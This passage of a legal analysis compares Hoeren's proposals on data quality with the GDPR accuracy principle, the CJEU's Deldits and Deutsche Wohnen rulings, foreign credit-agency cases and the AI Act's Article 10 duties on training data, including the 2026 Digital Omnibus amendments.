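Article 5 requires data to be "accurate" in the English text and *richtig* ("correct") in the German. Hoeren ties this difference to his distinction between accuracy in the engineer's sense and the correctness of a statement about a person, which is a yes-or-no matter. He finds the engineering sense in Article 5 and the yes-or-no sense in Article 16, on rectification, and Article 18, which restricts the use of disputed data while the controller checks them. He writes that the two concepts have nothing to do with each other, although he has just observed that Articles 16 and 18 deliberately adopt the wording of Article 5.

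The CJEU did not follow this division in *Deldits* (C-247/23). VP, an Iranian, obtained refugee status in Hungary using medical certificates of a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered VP as female and refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. In its press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the CJEU explains that accuracy must be judged by the purpose for which the authority collected the data. If the purpose was to identify VP, the entry should apparently refer to the gender VP lives in. The authority may ask for reasonable evidence but never for proof of surgery. The ruling, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), requires rectification under Article 16 where data are inaccurate "within the meaning of Article 5(1)(d)", so both articles use the same concept of accuracy.

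Hoeren was partly right, because accuracy depends on the use of the data, as he had said of data quality in general. After *Deldits*, this is also true of rectification. But accuracy can depend on purpose without being a matter of degree. Once the purpose of VP's entry is clear, the entry is either right or wrong. The dispute may then shift to the purpose. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the claimant in a later Hungarian case on the personal data and address register argued that the entry should reflect lived gender identity because the register records "sex" and not "sex at birth".

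Complaints about ChatGPT raise the question of accuracy for a system that produces sentences from probabilities. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that the chatbot gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, its operator OpenAI had replied that it could block such information but not correct it. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his children. A stated date of birth or murder conviction is either right or wrong, even if probabilities, as Hoeren holds, are neither. A task force of the European authorities had stated in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable answers is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. By mid-2025 neither complaint had produced a published decision, and it remained open what a company must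 do if it cannot correct an answer.

### A duty that does not depend on harm

Hoeren asks whether Article 5 is an "abstract strict liability tort". The phrase is probably a mistranslation. The works in his footnote are mostly about criminal law and deal with *abstrakte Gefährdungsdelikte*, offences of abstract endangerment. Drunk driving is the usual example, because a drunk driver commits an offence even on an empty road. An offence of concrete endangerment requires the driver to have put someone in danger. The distinction has nothing to do with compensation, and it doesn't remove the need for fault, since German law punishes drunk driving only if it is at least negligent.

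Hoeren asks whether a company breaches Article 5 by keeping inaccurate data that hurt nobody. In favour of a narrow reading, he cites an Australian report that considered it unreasonable to require steps that bring the individual no privacy benefit. Against it, he cites the growing dangers of large pools of data. His answer is confusing at first because he demands a restrictive interpretation and then accepts a broad one in the same paragraph. He seems to mean that the duty should apply whether or not anyone suffers harm, but that authorities should impose fines narrowly and cautiously. This position is sensible, but it undermines his own example of a credit agency that scores a borrower on his rich uncle's data. On the broad reading, the agency breaches Article 5 even though the borrower is happy with the score.

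Hoeren takes two foreign cases as models for how much checking the duty requires. In *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), a British credit agency kept listing a man as bankrupt for about four years after a court had rescinded the bankruptcy order. The English Court of Appeal held that the law required only reasonable steps, that what is reasonable depends on the case, and that there was no parallel duty in tort. In *Nammo v. TransUnion* (2010), a Canadian agency sent a bank information about the wrong person, and the bank refused Mr Nammo a loan. The Federal Court of Canada awarded him 5,000 Canadian dollars. It described accuracy as a continuing duty that begins before anyone complains and that an organisation cannot pass on to individuals. It also rejected the defence that the agency had followed industry standards, because a whole industry could otherwise lower the legal standard by being careless.

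The GDPR combines elements of both. Its requirement to take "every reasonable step" is close to the standard in *Smeaton*. But controllers must also be able to demonstrate that they comply, and they cannot do so by waiting for complaints. An agency in Equifax's position would now have to show what it does to learn of rescinded orders. The refusal of a tort claim in *Smeaton* also matters less under the GDPR, because Article 82 entitles individuals to compensation for material and non-material damage from an infringement. It does not exclude pure economic loss, and the controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible for the event. Article 82 therefore provides, within data protection law, the kind of claim between private parties that Hoeren wanted, although a company that loses a loan still cannot use it.

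### Fines since 2018

Hoeren doubted that an authority could base a fine on a word as vague as "accurate", because Article 103(2) of the German constitution requires the law to define a punishable act precisely. The CJEU has since held in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) that EU law alone sets the substantive conditions for GDPR fines. This weakens the argument from the German constitution, but the vagueness remains a concern because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires a legal basis for penalties.

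The judgment gives companies some protection against a vague rule, because an authority may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. But a company can still be fined if it "could not be unaware" that its conduct was unlawful, and the authority doesn't have to identify the employee responsible or show that management knew. A credit agency that receives proof of a mix-up and leaves the record unchanged would have a weak defence. Negligence would be much harder to establish if experts disagreed about whether a scoring model was accurate enough.

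*Deutsche Wohnen* was about deletion, which falls under principles in Article 5 other than accuracy. The housing company had kept tenants' payslips, bank statements and other documents in an archive that could not delete them, and in 2019 the Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI) fined it about €14.5 million. The Berlin regional court confirmed the infringement on 9 June 2026 (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026). Lauwereys (2026) reports in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* that the court cut the fine to €900,000 because the company had cooperated and worked on a lawful system.

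Berlin's data protection authority imposed just under €80,000 in fines in 2025, although it received more than 9,200 submissions that year, according to MLex's *Berlin data regulator issued €80,000 in fines in 2025* (2026). This is far from the "super-authority" Hoeren feared, and it fits his call for caution. However, this is only one authority, and its fines would probably also be low if it rarely looked for inaccurate data.

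## The duties Hoeren proposed and those of the AI Act

In the last of his ten theses, Hoeren proposes that the law distinguish between the input, processing and output of an analysis, and give buyers, customers and affected people their own legal claims. His proposal includes no fines or supervisory authorities. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also contains rules on data quality, but as public duties of companies that develop or use certain AI systems. The two overlap in content, but this doesn't show that one influenced the other.

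### Input, processing and output

Under the tenth thesis, a seller of data would have to meet "classic" quality standards that form part of the usual contract terms. Hoeren says these include above all the criteria of availability, which in his five-level model are accessibility and timeliness. This is an odd priority, because payment records can arrive on time and be easy to access even if many of them belong to the wrong company.

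The analyst would owe the customer the same kind of quality, in particular results fit for the customer's purpose. A bank that ordered a score for consumer loans could complain about one derived from business loans, even if every record was correct.

People without a contract would have to rely on tort law. Hoeren proposes that a breach of the quality standards should count in the test for negligence under §§ 823(1) and 824 BGB. A rejected loan applicant could then point to the standard instead of having to work out what a careful analyst does. But this would not close the gap Hoeren criticizes in his third thesis, because § 823(1) would still exclude pure economic loss and § 824 would still require a false statement of fact.

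Two further duties would make a breach easier to prove. Analysts would have to record the tools they used and disclose the basis of their assessments to customers and affected people. Hoeren models the record on § 28b BDSG but would extend it from scores about individuals to big data analysis in general. For credit scores, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and the new § 37a BDSG have since given individuals, but not companies, much of the disclosure he wanted.

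Lawyers and computer scientists would work out the standards together, perhaps within ISO, and courts would use them to decide what a buyer may expect and how careful an analyst must be. In *Responsibility for data quality*, Gesmann-Nuissl and Kirchner (2018) similarly conclude that case law is only a first step and that only technical standards from private bodies can reliably close the gap.

The danger is that the industry would write its own law. In his 2018 chapter, Hoeren endorses the warning in *Nammo* that the practices of a whole industry may be too lax. He was discussing Article 5 GDPR, but the warning applies at least as much to his tenth thesis, since companies that sell and analyse data would probably supply many of the experts. German courts can limit the danger because they treat technical standards as evidence of the necessary care and may demand more than the standards require.

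### Hacker's rules for training data

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, treats the quality of training data much more fully. Hacker's *A legal framework for AI training data* (2021) develops a quality regime for data sets that also addresses discrimination and applies whether or not data protection law does. This resembles Hoeren's sixth thesis, but Hacker has a better reason for it. He and Lauri Wessel explain in a chapter of Rostalski's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) that the GDPR covers only personal data, while developers often remove identifying information before training. Synthetic data, which a computer generates, do not relate to a real person. The accuracy principle therefore does not apply to much of the data used to train AI systems.

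Hacker and Wessel start from familiar criteria such as correctness, completeness, consistency and timeliness. For AI they add balance between legally protected groups. They also add representativeness, which means that the data cover the kinds of people or things the system will later assess. For example, excellent data on students' creditworthiness may be unsuitable for a system that assesses pensioners. Hoeren's five-level model has no separate criterion for representativeness, although one could treat it as part of fitness.

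They also give a reason to doubt the view in Hoeren's 2018 chapter that the market and general civil law should deal with companies that use outdated or incorrect data. A customer who buys a trained model often cannot tell how good the underlying data were. If good and bad models look alike to the customer, the developer has less reason to pay for checking the data. A warranty claim doesn't help much either, because the customer has to notice the defect first.

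Hacker and Wessel's survey of quality criteria and existing law cites Herbert Zech's article on liability for training data but not Hoeren. In *AI in EU Law*, Hacker (2026) returns to the AI Act's data governance duties and examines them alongside the GDPR and copyright law.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, border control and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. The list does not include the scoring of companies, so the Act, like the GDPR, leaves out companies harmed by flawed data. The Act also does not cover a scorecard whose rules people have written entirely by hand, because that is not an AI system. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must publish a summary of their training content,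 but Article 10 does not apply to the models as such.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. They cover training data, validation data for tuning the system, and testing data for measuring its performance before release. If a system does not learn from data, only the testing data have to comply.

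Article 10(2), whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data governance, meaning procedures for choosing, preparing and checking data. These procedures must cover the data's origin, the original purpose of collection for personal data, and labelling, cleaning and updating. The provider must also assess whether it has enough suitable data and identify gaps that prevent compliance. It must look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them.

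Hoeren argued in his seventh thesis that the law should stop opposing scoring and instead regulate how companies assess data. Article 10(2) of the AI Act takes roughly this approach. Among other things, it requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. The weak point of Google Flu Trends was its assumption about what its data measured.

Article 10(3) requires the data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must be appropriate, including, where applicable, for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may combine several data sets to meet these requirements. Under Article 10(4), the data must take account of the place and circumstances of use as far as the purpose requires.

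### Why "free of errors" did not survive

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without qualification. A single typing error would have made a data set non-compliant under a literal reading. If a data set has a million entries, each with a 99.999% chance of being correct independently of the others, it will contain ten errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000.

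The proposal's own recitals used softer wording, under which data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative and free of errors. The Council added "to the best extent possible" in December 2022. The law firm guide *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, by Baker Botts, shows that the Parliament's version of June 2023 already included "sufficiently representative". The final text combines the Council's and the Parliament's phrases.

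Hacker and Wessel describe correctness and completeness as matters of degree and note that collecting and checking data is expensive. There is also the technical objection that removing errors does not always improve a system, as an experiment by Felix Neutatz and Ziawasch Abedjan in the same volume shows. They used clean and dirty versions of two data sets, one on flight delays and one from the US census. Cleaning the flight data before training made the model more accurate on both clean and dirty test data. Cleaning the census data before training made the model less accurate on dirty test data, and a model trained and tested on dirty data did as well as one trained and tested on clean data. A plausible explanation is that the model trained on clean data had not learned to handle the errors in the dirty test data. Two data sets are too few to show how often cleaning has this effect.

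Privacy is another reason. Developers sometimes add small random errors to personal data so that nobody can recognise an individual, and the Act's recitals state that the new wording should not hinder such techniques.

The wording still leaves a lot open, such as whether cost counts in deciding what is possible. In its summary of Article 10, the Commission omits the qualification and says that data sets must be free of errors, though it adds that its summaries are not binding. If 2,000 of 100,000 payment records belonged to the wrong company, the provider would clearly have breached the 2021 wording. Under the final wording, its defence would be weak if it had not compared even a small sample with the original invoices.

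Hacker and Wessel also criticised the proposal for omitting timeliness from its test. The final Article 10(3) still omits it, although Article 10(2) lists updating among the operations that data governance must cover.

### The record about one applicant

Article 10 does little for a person whose file contains someone else's unpaid invoice. If such mistakes are rare and random, they hardly change what a model learns from a hundred thousand files. But a single mistake in the data that the model later receives about an applicant can cost her the loan. (Random mistakes are also the harmless case for training. If mix-ups mostly affect people with a few common surnames, the model may learn to distrust a whole group.)

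The Act's rule for data entered during use is much shorter. Article 26(4) requires a deployer (an organisation that uses a high-risk system) to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. It does not require the data to be correct. An unpaid invoice is relevant to creditworthiness, and it is hard to see what would make one invoice representative. The applicant therefore has to rely on the accuracy principle and the right to rectification in the GDPR, which Hoeren considered misplaced.

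Hoeren's proposal is better on this point because it covers all input data, whether used to train a system or to assess a particular person. It would also cover data about companies.

### Who owes what to whom

The AI Act requires a record and disclosures similar to those Hoeren wanted, but mostly for different people. Providers must draw up technical documentation describing where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. This documentation must enable authorities to assess compliance, and a rejected applicant has no general right to see it. Deployers receive instructions for use, which include information on the data where appropriate. If a decision seriously affects an applicant, she can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, unless other EU law already gives her this right.

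| Matter | Hoeren's proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of data | The seller owes the buyer contractual quality; the buyer has warranty claims | The provider must examine the origin and suitability of the data; authorities can impose fines |
| Development | The analyst records its tools, which helps others to prove a breach | The provider follows Article 10 and documents this for the authorities |
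| Data entered during use | The same contractual standards apply as for other input | A deployer that controls the data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative; authorities can impose fines |
| Results | The analyst owes the customer results that are fit for purpose; the customer has contract claims | The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |
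| People affected | They can claim damages if tort law protects them and the breach was negligent | They can demand an explanation and complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no claim for damages |

The Act comes closest to Hoeren's contractual approach in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of components or services for it to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to make breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty covers a firm that labels data, since labelling is a service. It is less clear whether it covers a firm that only sells a data set, because the provision does not mention data.

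Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. The provider of a credit-scoring system first assesses its own compliance, without an outside examiner, before any authority is involved. Hoeren's objection that supervisors lack mathematicians applies less to the AI Act than to the GDPR, because the Act requires authorities to employ people who understand AI and data. It also generally leaves banks' systems to financial supervisors, who already examine banks' risk models.

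### Could a breach lead to damages?

German law might supply the missing claim for damages. Under § 823(2) BGB, anyone who culpably breaches a statute intended to protect another person must compensate that person. Unlike § 823(1), this provision can cover pure economic loss. A statute qualifies if it is meant to protect individuals, not only the public, against the kind of harm that occurred. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duties meet this test.

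The text of the AI Act supports a claim, since Article 10 expressly mentions fundamental rights and discrimination, and the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because it can decide whether a person gets access to money or housing. The diesel cases also support a claim. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21, 2023), the CJEU held that EU vehicle approval rules protect individual buyers as well as the public. The Federal Court of Justice, which had previously held the opposite, then allowed buyers of cars with unlawful emissions controls to claim damages under § 823(2), usually between 5% and 15% of the price.

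But the CJEU relied on the certificate of conformity that every car buyer receives from the manufacturer. A loan applicant receives nothing comparable from the provider of a scoring system, and may not know who the provider is. A broad claim would also expose providers to indeterminate liability, which has long worried judges, under a test as vague as "to the best extent possible".

The duty to look for discriminatory bias is probably the best candidate for a protective statute, because it plainly concerns the people the system assesses. The documentation duties are the weakest candidates, since they mainly help authorities. Even if a court accepted one of these duties as a protective statute, the applicant would still have to prove that flawed training data caused her rejection.

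A court could avoid the question by following Hoeren. If a claimant already has a claim under § 824 for a false statement of fact, the court could use Article 10 or a technical standard as a guide to the care the defendant should have taken. That would make existing claims easier to win without creating new ones.

### Sensitive data, dates and standards

As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed uses, including credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will instead follow requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation.

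If a provider puts a scoring system on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. It is debatable whether retraining the same model on new data is such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The AI Act's rules on sensitive data have already changed. To check whether its system rejects members of an ethnic minority too often, a provider usually needs data on ethnic origin, which Article 9 GDPR generally prohibits it from processing. Leaving such data out does not prevent discrimination, because a model can infer group membership from other information. Neutatz and Abedjan give the example of postcodes, which can reveal race in the United States. Hacker and Wessel warned that the legal risk discouraged developers from making their data more balanced. *Using sensitive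 data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the original Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

The Digital Omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which has applied since 27 July 2026. It extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige them to carry out such tests. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The company must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

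The postponement of Article 10 also supports Hoeren's complaint about missing standards, because the recitals of the Digital Omnibus give the late arrival of technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on the task of writing a standard for the quality and governance of AI data sets, numbered prEN 18284 in draft. If the Commission publishes the reference of such a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 10, and the Digital Omnibus extended this task to the deployer's duties in Article 26.

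International standards have advanced further. ISO published the introductory part of ISO/IEC 5259 in 2024, followed by parts on measuring and managing data quality for machine learning and, in 2025, a part on governance. Complying with these standards does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. VDI, the German engineers' association, has a series on big data in manufacturing, VDI/VDE 3714, which includes a part on data quality. Two companies trading machine data could refer to that part in their contract, which is close to what Hoeren had in mind.

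Hoeren's warning about lax industry standards matters more under the Act than under his own proposal. A civil court can require more care than a technical standard does, whereas an authority must start by presuming that following a recognised European standard is enough. As a safeguard, the Commission can adopt its own specifications if the standards bodies deliver no standards or their standards do not protect fundamental rights well enough.
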